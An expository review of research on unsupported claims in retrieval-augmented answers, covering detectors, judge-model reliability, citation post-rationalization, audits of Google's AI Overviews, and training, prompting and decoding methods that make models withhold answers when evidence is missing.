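Judge models are expensive to run on every sentence. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a cheaper method that reuses an idea from earlier work on summaries. A small language model reads the finished answer twice, once with the passages $c$ and once without them. For a sentence with $n$ tokens, the detector calculates the average change in log-probability, which for each token $y_t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

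$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the tokens in "It reopened in September 2024" have an average log-probability of −0.6 with the passages and −2.1 without them. The gap is 1.5, so the sentence depends heavily on the passages. If "Once the repairs were complete" averages −1.0 with the passages and −1.2 without them, the gap is 0.2. The detector flags small gaps because the words were nearly as likely without the passages.

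Bouke tested this on 600 RAGTruth answers with six small models from four families. A random unsupported sentence ranked as more suspicious than a random supported one 71.7% to 74.5% of the time, depending on the model. Training a classifier on several related measurements raised this to 77.3%. The simple version, without the classifier, beat an entailment model and roughly matched trained fact-checkers that read one chunk of the source at a time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model, it used about 1/47 as much computation as a 14-billion-parameter judge.

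The judge and a fact-checker that read the whole source were both more accurate than Bouke's signal, and adding the signal didn't improve them. The method was weakest on questions with short answers, where the scoring model may be able to predict the answer without the source, so a supported sentence can have a small gap.

The detector can also make the opposite error and miss an unsupported claim, because the gap measures whether a claim depends on the passages, not whether they support it. The library answer took its Sunday hours from Passage B, so removing the passages would probably make those hours much less likely. The detector would then rate the sentence as well grounded, even though the passage describes a different library. This method should therefore be better at finding details added from memory than details taken from a similar but wrong passage.

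### Repairing the flagged claims

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair unsupported claims in the 916 RAGTruth answers that a trained detector had flagged. They deleted each claim, replaced it with text from the source, or had a model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried a simpler repair, deleting the claim only as a last resort.

One claim was that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source gave the possible sentence but not the date of the arrest. Deleting the claim removed the supported part too, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept that part.

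Three judge models then read every version. The table gives the share of answers in which each judge still found unsupported content:

| Judge | Original | Claims deleted | Replaced with source text | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Rewriting achieved almost nothing with Gemma as the judge, but cut the share of faulty answers by 28 percentage points with Qwen.

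The Qwen results are also biased toward showing improvement, because the same model chose which claims to repair. If Qwen wrongly labels a claim unsupported, deleting that claim will count as an improvement when Qwen scores the answer. The Llama results are therefore better evidence, and they still show a clear reduction in unsupported claims.

The judges were too strict even before the repairs. Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 answers, but Gemma flagged unsupported content in all but seven answers, so it must have flagged at least 169 of the clean ones. The repair system made a similar mistake, editing 83.5% of the clean answers.

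Keeping more text isn't always better for the reader. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambiance with a sentence from the source about a confusing menu. The new sentence was accurate but unrelated to the original point. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired answers were still useful or complete, so their results can't show which repair users would prefer.

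### How reliable are judge models?

Mohammadi's results also changed with the choice of judge, and larger studies of judge models give more reason for caution. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges chose the better of two answers and never had to decide whether a passage supported a claim, so their error rates don't apply directly here, but several of the lessons do.

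A judge can agree with people often without being any good at finding errors. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are supported. A judge that approves everything will agree with a careful human 90% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the 21 judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51.

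Norman and colleagues attribute this drop to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it. If the three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement figures exclude cases that people labelled as ties, but kappa apparently includes them, so much of the drop probably comes from judges having trouble with ties.

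A judge's performance on one test poorly predicted its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the better answer is objectively correct. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of judge mattered far more than on MT-Bench.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Qwen3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time it judged the same pairs, but it favoured answers in one position about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions. A judge that always treats a confident paraphrase as supported would give equally stable verdicts. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so they might judge better in normal use.

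The most useful way to test a judge that detects unsupported claims in a RAG system is probably to run it on a few hundred human-labelled claims from the system's own documents, counting missed problems and false alarms separately. Xu and colleagues ran a similar but smaller test before using a judge on Google's answers.

### Citations added after the answer

Many systems attach a source to each sentence, which gives the reader a page to check. But the source may have had no part in producing the sentence. Wallat and colleagues describe several ways to add citations. A system can write an answer from memory and then search for pages that support it. It can also write from retrieved passages and then search separately for citations. In both cases the citation can't show where the sentence came from. A model that writes the citations along with the answer is more likely to cite what it used,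 but isn't guaranteed to.

According to Google's *AI features and your website*, as it stood in May 2026, Google's models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response, so its search answers may include sources found at that stage. This doesn't establish how the system links any particular sentence to a page.

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then cites whatever appears to match. They tested for it with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model first drafts an answer without citations, then writes one with citations. The researchers took a short phrase from a cited answer, added it to a document that the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. The phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", was usually two to four tokens long, so it added no real information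 to the document.

When the phrase was added to a relevant but uncited document, the model cited that document for the phrase 57% of the time, compared with 12% when it was added to a random document. Both rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

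They counted every case, whether or not the phrase came up again, and subtracted how often the model would have cited the altered document anyway. Across three sets of questions about Wikipedia, about 13% of citations moved to the document with the planted words, ranging from 9.1% to 14.8% by set. On web pages from RAGTruth, 2.9% moved. The different counting method may explain part of the drop from 57%, but the two experiments also used very different models and prompts.

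The subtraction matters most for documents the model had already cited for something else. Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 55% for these. In Khan and Bhuyan's version, the altered document appeared somewhere among the citations 79% to 90% of the time, which is less alarming given that the figure for the unaltered prompts was 100% by design. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

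The researchers also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. One agent, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on the RAGTruth questions, and the study was large enough to rule out an improvement of about seven points or more.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of these results. Once a passage contains "Heath Ledger plays the", a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiment shows that matching words can change which passage the model cites, but it doesn't prove that the model took the answer from memory.

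A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true can use any page that supports it, even if the system didn't rely on that page. A lawyer or doctor may also need to know whether the system relied on the current statute or guideline, because an answer from the model's memory won't change when the document does.

### How often Google's AI Overviews lack support

Xu and colleagues found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results, lacked support in the cited pages. They sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google returned an Overview for 7,583 of them. About half of the queries were about sports, so the sample doesn't represent everything people search for.

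The researchers used Grok 4.1 Fast to extract the claims and compare each one with the text of all the pages that its Overview cited. They could check 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews:

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page reports |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., judging by earlier ceremonies |
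| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, though another page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, though a page describes a flyby |
| Not found in the cited pages | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% in the news. Only 41.9% of the Overviews had every claim supported, and 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims. Xu and colleagues found little connection between the credibility of the cited sites and how well the Overviews matched them.

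The 11.0% figure could be too high because the researchers didn't collect text from YouTube, Reddit, Facebook and other social sites, which the Overviews often cited. If those sites supported every contradicted or missing claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because a page that contradicts a claim still does so even if a video supports the claim. Reclassifying only the missing claims would lower the rate to about 6.7%. Weather forecasts and school closures also caused false alarms because the cited pages had changed before the researchers saved them.

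Other choices make the figure too low. A page about last year's ceremony doesn't establish when this year's will end, so at least some of the 4.4% in the second row would fail a stricter definition of support.

The judge looks fairly reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 that counted against Google. But they checked each verdict only against the pages the judge had matched to the claim, so they might have missed support on other pages.

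*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found far less support in an audit of 3,474 AI Overviews from medical searches, which contained 24,060 statements. About a fifth of the statements made factual claims with no citation. An automatic checker called HallOumi judged that the cited text supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements the researchers could score. HallOumi was stricter than human reviewers, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%.

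Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of health claims, though their sample had only 74 health Overviews. They accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while the medical audit compared each statement with the citation attached to it. An Overview that placed a correct citation beside the wrong sentence could therefore pass Xu and colleagues' test but fail the medical audit.

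The medical audit also scored statements that may each have contained several facts, but this probably explains only part of the gap. If a statement had three facts, each with an independent 95% chance of support, all three would be supported 86% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from misplaced citations, the checkers or the queries unless both methods are applied to the same answers.

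Earlier results for other products don't help much with this question. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search tools in March 2025 and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news. But it tested whether the tools could identify news articles, and companies have since replaced the models behind the tools.

### Search failures and writing failures

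None of these audits can separate a retriever's mistakes from a generator's, because auditors see the finished answer and its citations but not the passages the model received. If no cited page supports an answer's claim that AXS has Coachella tickets, the retriever may have found nothing about tickets and the generator may have supplied the claim from memory. The generator may also have received a page that did mention AXS, but the system cited a different one.

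When a cited page contradicts a claim, the error is more likely to have come from the generator, because the retriever found a page on the right subject. But the system may have given the model only part of that page.

Controlled experiments avoid this uncertainty by fixing the passages. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, and RAGTruth stores the source each answer was written from, so errors in those tests come from the generator. These experiments can't show how often a real search engine finds the wrong page.

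An outside auditor could better judge why an answer contains unsupported claims by adding Joren and colleagues' test for sufficient context, to check whether the cited pages together answer the query. If they do, poor search results are a less likely cause. Researchers could determine the cause more directly if Google gave them the passages its model received.

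## How training makes models answer or withhold

When a search finds too little to support an answer, the model can withhold one. Whether it does depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam in which a student loses nothing by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for withholding an answer. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and withholding earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank one with the same knowledge that withholds answers when unsure, which gives developers a reason to train models to guess.

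Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it should withhold. With $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the expected score at the same confidence is 0.2, so the model should answer.

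Partial credit for withholding has the same effect. If a wrong answer scores 0 and withholding scores 0.75, the 60% guess again scores lower on average than "I don't know".

### From memory to passages

Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss questions that a model answers from memory, such as a person's birthday, and part of their theory applies mainly to these questions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A retrieved passage that states the birthday largely removes that problem.

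Kalai and colleagues point out that the scoring argument also applies to RAG, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't settle the question. But the argument concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether the passages support it. Suppose the passages omit the library's Sunday hours, and the model is 95% sure from memory that the library closes on Sundays. Even with a target of 0.9, the model should answer, although the passages don't support its answer. To discourage unsupported answers, the scoring has to account for what the passages contain.

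The argument also covers only which behaviour scores best, not how a given model will behave once the rules change. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for errors in tests of models that included the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same and remained just as useful for ranking their answers, but they still failed to withhold answers when that confidence was too low to justify the risk of a penalty.

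Training models on the confidence targets themselves works better. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned to withhold answers more often as the stated target rose. When training rewarded only correct answers, the target barely affected how often the model withheld them.

### What reasoning training does to withholding

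*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise or lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. A few of the datasets supply passages, but many do not, so the results apply only partly to RAG.

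The models almost always withheld an answer on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never did on a set of medical questions that lacked patient details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. These results rely on a small judge model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the ordinary models their developers had started from. When they should have withheld an answer, the reasoning versions did so 24% less on average. They were also worse at withholding on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made withholding no better or worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

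To find where in training the problem arises, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage:

1. Imitating example answers improved withholding on most kinds of unanswerable question, but made it sharply worse when the context lacked a necessary detail. The researchers suspect that the examples included few such questions.
2. Training on preferences between pairs of answers brought further improvement on most kinds of question.
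3. Rewarding answers that a program could verify as correct reduced withholding.

The scoring argument predicts this last result. *Abstain-R1* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for reasoning assumes every question is solvable and gives no reward for refusing. However, Tülu 3 is only one family of models, and its final training stage also taught the model to follow instructions.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

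A reasoning model may write that information is missing and then give a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this in their tests. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to express the difference.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. They used questions with a missing premise, drawn from maths, science, history and medicine. A judge model read each response and recorded whether the reasoning had recognised the missing information and whether the final answer withheld. Their main measure is the share of recognised gaps that led to withholding:

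$$\text{A@D} = \frac{\text{responses that notice the gap and withhold}}{\text{responses that notice the gap}}$$

The table compares the models as released with three attempts to improve them:

| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Withheld | Withheld after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
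| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

As released, both models answered more than half of the questions on which they had noticed the problem. But failure to notice was the larger cause of unsupported answers. DeepSeek answered 81.4% of the questions, and in about two-thirds of those cases its reasoning had never mentioned a gap. (For Qwen3 after ordinary reinforcement learning, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 77.8%, not 69.4%, which would leave a wider gap between noticing and withholding.)

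Judge-Then-Solve, the researchers' own method, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it starts solving. It first learns the format from 1,091 examples. In each one, the model checks the information, writes ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE, and stops to withhold if it has written the second. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for keeping to the format, acting on its own verdict and getting the result right:

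| | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Not enough information | 0 | 0 | +1 |

In the bottom row, the model gets no reward for any answer, however confident it is. Unlike the confidence target, the reward therefore depends on whether the question contains enough information. Some doubt about that isn't enough to make withholding the better choice. On this table alone, a model that expects to get 90% of answerable questions right gains by withholding only if it puts the chance that the question is answerable below about 34%.

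The rise to over 99% in the last column is partly due to the format, which requires a model to stop after writing UNANSWERABLE. The change in the noticing rate is more informative. DeepSeek's rate nearly doubled, but Qwen3's was no higher than with a simple instruction. Most of the training questions were mathematical, so the tests on history and medicine covered new subjects. None of the tests used a retriever, and a missing number in a maths problem may be easier to spot than a missing link between two passages.

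### Learning from passages with the support removed

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trained models on retrieved passages directly. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning for RAG shows a model how to answer from good passages but never what to do without them. Their method, Regime Boundary Alignment, pairs each question with three contexts:

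- $C^+$ contains the supporting passages, and the target is the correct answer $g$.
- $C^\pm$ adds distracting or conflicting passages, and the target is still $g$.
- $C^0$ keeps the distracting passages but removes the support, and the target is $a_0$, the sentence "Insufficient information."

Training minimises the sum of three terms, each of which is small when the model gives its target a high probability:

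$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(g \mid q, C^+) - \log p(g \mid q, C^\pm) - 0.5\,\log p(a_0 \mid q, C^0)$$

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 2,147 of these sets and tested it on 863 other questions. A version trained without the last term answered 66.1% of questions correctly when the passages supported an answer, but it also answered every question when they didn't. With the full method, accuracy on supported questions stayed at 66.1%, and the model answered none of the unsupported ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same change. Needless withholding was close to zero. The withholding score in the worst of three training runs implies about two mistakes in 1,726 cases.

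The choice of passages for $C^0$ mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues took them from other questions, the trained model still answered 66.6% of unsupported questions. It had apparently learned to withhold an answer when the passages were off-topic, but not when they were related to the question and lacked the answer.

The trained model also withheld answers when a different kind of retriever failed, answering only 0.1% of those questions. But it answered 83.1% of questions when the context contained only one of the supporting passages, and between 76.5% and 99.3% on artificial examples of insufficient evidence. A likely reason is that every training context with a genuine supporting passage had an answer as its target, so the model could learn to answer whenever the context contained one.

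The $C^\pm$ examples also have a drawback. If the added passage contradicts the supporting passage, as the council newsletter contradicts the newspaper, the model learns to state one month and leave out the other.

### Adding partial evidence to the training data

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, included partial evidence in training. They built four contexts for each of 2,400 questions. For the question of when *Parasite*'s director was born, the contexts could look like this:

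| Level | Context | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An article about Korean cinema | Withhold |
| 1 | A passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director | Withhold |
| 2 | The same passage and one giving Bong's birth year | 1969 |
| 3 | Both passages and one about the film's awards | 1969 |

For level $i$, let $s_i$ be the log-probability of the start of the correct answer minus that of the withholding token. A positive score means the model prefers to answer. One term in the training objective pushes the scores on either side of the boundary apart:

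$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flip}} = \max(0,\, s_1 + m) + \max(0,\, m - s_2)$$

If the margin $m$ is 1, $s_1$ is 0.5 and $s_2$ is 3, the second part is zero because the model's preference for the answer at level 2 already exceeds the margin. The first part is 1.5, and training reduces it to zero by lowering $s_1$ to −1. Other terms train the model to produce the correct output at each level, penalize drops in confidence when evidence is added, and preserve its ability to answer ordinary questions.

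After training only on answerable examples, Qwen2.5 3B gave unsupported answers to 77.8% of new questions with insufficient evidence. The rate was 9.5% when training also included such questions and used a boundary term. A simpler method trained on the same contexts without that term reached 10.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the examples with insufficient evidence.

A major drawback was that the model withheld answers to 23.4% of answerable questions, and the simpler method to 23.6%. The results come from one small model and one training run, with test questions from the same three datasets as the training questions, so they don't show how the model would handle a new kind of defective evidence. Even on one of those datasets, where passages often named the right people or places but lacked the fact connecting them, the rate of unsupported answers was 18.0%.

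### Whether memory counts as support

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, set a different goal. They first sampled answers without passages to find out what the model knew, then had GPT-4o judge whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. The preferred response depends on both:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Correct answer | Correct answer, from memory |
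| **Model doesn't know it** | Correct answer | "I don't know" |

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to a rejected one. In the bottom-right cell, the rejected responses include the correct answer, to discourage lucky guesses. In the top-right cell, ERA deliberately teaches the model to give answers that the passages don't support, whereas Regime Boundary Alignment would train it to withhold. ERA therefore suits a trivia assistant better than a system for reading contracts.

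ERA also trains two small classifiers to estimate whether retrieval has found the answer. One sees only the question, and the other also sees the passages. Each divides its belief between "supported" ($b$), "unsupported" ($d$) and "uncertain", and the method measures their disagreement as

$$\kappa = b_1 d_2 + d_1 b_2$$

If the first classifier gives 0.7 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the second gives 0.2 and 0.6, $\kappa$ is 0.44. Training puts more weight on examples with a high $\kappa$, provided the second classifier is fairly certain. Shin and colleagues describe the disagreement between the classifiers as a conflict between memory and passages, but it is about whether the search succeeded, not what the answer is.

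Llama 3.1 8B trained with ERA declined to answer 75.9% of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer, compared with 59.6% for an earlier preference-training method. But only 50.6% of the ERA-trained model's refusals were on such questions, so about half were needless. Qwen3 8B declined to answer 40.8% of the unanswerable questions, and 71.5% of its refusals were justified.

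Shin and colleagues also built a test from Wikipedia's lists of events between 2010 and 2025, and altered some passages to make them wrong. The earlier method withheld answers far too often on this test. ERA's answers scored about twice as high, and it was still good at withholding. This is some evidence that its gains extend beyond the training datasets.

### The cost in refused questions

The obvious objection to such training is that a model can avoid unsupported answers by refusing everything. Three of the methods have figures for both kinds of error:

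| Study | Model | Answered without enough evidence | Withheld despite enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | DeepSeek 14B | 81.4% → 11.5% | 0% → 7.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 78.9% → 27.6% | 0% → 5.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 100% → 0% with no support, 100% → 83.1% with partial support | Close to 0% after training |
| Sato and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | 77.8% → 9.5% | 0% → 23.4% |

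The starting figures for Gu and colleagues describe the models as released. In the other two studies, they describe models trained only to answer.

Training that reduces unsupported answers but increases needless refusals is worthwhile only if retrieval fails often enough. If the two errors are equally bad, the change in DeepSeek is a net benefit when more than about 10% of questions lack enough evidence. For Qwen2.5 3B, the threshold is about 26%, which is higher than the share of FreshQA questions that lacked sufficient context in Joren and colleagues' study. An increase in needless refusals as large as Qwen2.5's would therefore be hard to justify for some systems.

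Counting refusals overstates the loss in accuracy, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong. Qwen2.5's exact-match accuracy on answerable questions was 45.9% after boundary training and 54.6% after answer-only training. That 8.7-point loss is much smaller than the 23.4% of questions it declined to answer.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents like those in RAG-Stress. In one set-up, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led to refusals on 99.9% of questions. By the scoring argument, an agent with that reward should refuse only when it is less than 5% confident. But early in training an agent may be right so rarely that refusing earns more reward, and once it always refuses, it gets no more practice at answering. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals produced too few refusals instead,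 with rates stuck at around 10% to 13%.

These methods also train a model to make one decision for the whole question, either a full answer or "Insufficient information", so it isn't trained to give the library's reopening month while withholding only its Sunday hours.

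## Prompts, decoding rules and pipeline steps that reduce unsupported answers

Retraining a model requires labelled examples and access to its weights, and many developers have neither. They can still change the instructions in the prompt, the rule that chooses each token, or the steps that run before and after the model generates an answer.

### Instructions to withhold

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest change. Mohammadi's instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims about parts of a question that the material didn't cover. However, the instruction that Wang and colleagues tested in MisleadQA lowered accuracy even when the gold passage was present.

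Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether such instructions work equally well for missing and false evidence. The experiment used compressed versions of three small models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Setiawan took 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 500 from HotpotQA. Each prompt contained five passages, in one of four conditions:

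- **Supportive:** only gold passages.
- **Degraded:** gold passages in three of the five places, and high-ranking passages without the answer in the other two.
- **Missing:** five high-ranking passages without the answer.
- **Misleading:** four passages without the answer, and a gold passage edited to give a wrong one.

One question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The gold passage names Tami Lynn, and the edited version names Anne Archer. The misleading condition covers only the 532 of 1,000 questions that allowed a clean replacement.

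The baseline prompt told the model to answer "using ONLY the provided context". A second prompt also told it to withhold if the context didn't contain enough information. A third asked it to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient before deciding. Setiawan also tried two checks that compare the passages with the model's memory. The table averages the results over the three models and two datasets:

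| Method | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Needlessly withheld, degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to withhold | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Instruction with reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Comparison with the memory answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Entailment check on the memory answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

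The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from supportive passages under the second prompt.

With the instruction to withhold answers, no model answered more than 1% of the questions whose evidence was missing. When given a misleading passage, the models answered between 13.6% of questions (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions). About 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, and 3% were correct.

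Setiawan attributes this to the instruction, which has the model check whether the passages contain enough information, not whether the information is right. A passage stating that Anne Archer sang the song is enough to answer the question, so a model that follows the instruction should answer. Reasoning about sufficiency leads to the same result.

The models had little other information to use, since no other passage contradicted the edited one and they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages. Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading condition as a failure, but "Anne Archer" is faithful to the passage. The result is therefore better evidence that an instruction can't enable models to detect false passages than that the models failed to follow it.

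The prompts' output format may account for some of the near-perfect results for missing evidence. Every prompt, including the baseline, made the model write "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field before answering. Even with the baseline prompt, Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence, so this decision step may have helped those two models more than the instruction did. The decision step could also help explain why Chen and colleagues' models answered so many more questions without enough evidence.

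Even when the passages were supportive, the instruction suppressed 378 answers, 45.8% of which had been correct.

The models withheld answers much more often on HotpotQA's misleading passages than on those for Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a changed name disrupts the links between facts in a multi-step question. A simpler explanation may be that the evidence was incomplete, because each HotpotQA question has two gold passages and the misleading set seems to include only the edited one.

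Longer prompts don't seem to help much either. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with prompts of 40, 195 and 1,965 words. It scored refusals by F1, which is high only if a model refuses most unanswerable questions and few others. Without extra training, no model scored above 0.429 with any prompt. After training on examples of judging each document before answering, every model scored at least 0.826.

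### Checking the passages against memory

In both of Setiawan's memory checks, the system first gives the model the question again without passages. If the model declines to answer or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise, the first check withholds that answer if its words don't largely match those of the answer from memory. The second check withholds it if an entailment model finds that any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

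Both checks reduced answers from misleading passages to about 14%. But the first also withheld an answer to 49.8% of the questions that the model could answer correctly from supportive passages, and the second to 31.0%. These small models were often confident and wrong, so a wrong answer from memory could lead to the rejection of a correct passage. The word comparison can also reject two correct answers because they are worded differently, which may explain why it withheld more answers.

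The entailment check fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage, because the two then agree. Setiawan presents both checks as ways to study the problem, not as methods for real systems.

### Context-aware decoding

An instruction leaves it to the model to decide how much weight the passages get. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, increases that weight directly. The system runs the model twice for each token, once with the passages and once without them, and combines the logits:

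$$\ell_{\text{new}} = (1+a)\,\ell_{\text{with}} - a\,\ell_{\text{without}}$$

When $a$ is 0, this is ordinary decoding. A larger $a$ gives an advantage to tokens that the passages made more likely. Suppose the model remembers that the library was to reopen in July, and the only passage gives September. These are invented logits for the next token, with $a = 1$:

| Token | With the passage | Without it | New logit |
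|---|---|---|---|
| "July" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| "September" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

Ordinary decoding picks "July", because 2.0 is more than 1.5, while the new rule picks "September". Any value of $a$ above 0.25 would change the choice in this example. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "September" would rise from 38% to 82%.

Shi and colleagues report that the method improved LLaMA's summaries by 14.3% on factuality measures and was particularly effective when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training.

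But the formula does not account for whether the passage is right. If the newspaper had misprinted the month and the library had reopened in July, the logits could be the same, and the rule would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The rule can also boost a near miss, such as Alder Road's opening hours, because the model would be unlikely to produce them without Passage B.

*Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found this weakness when models answered questions about images. A similar rule with fixed weights beat most earlier decoding methods when retrieval was good, but its results fell markedly as retrieval got worse.

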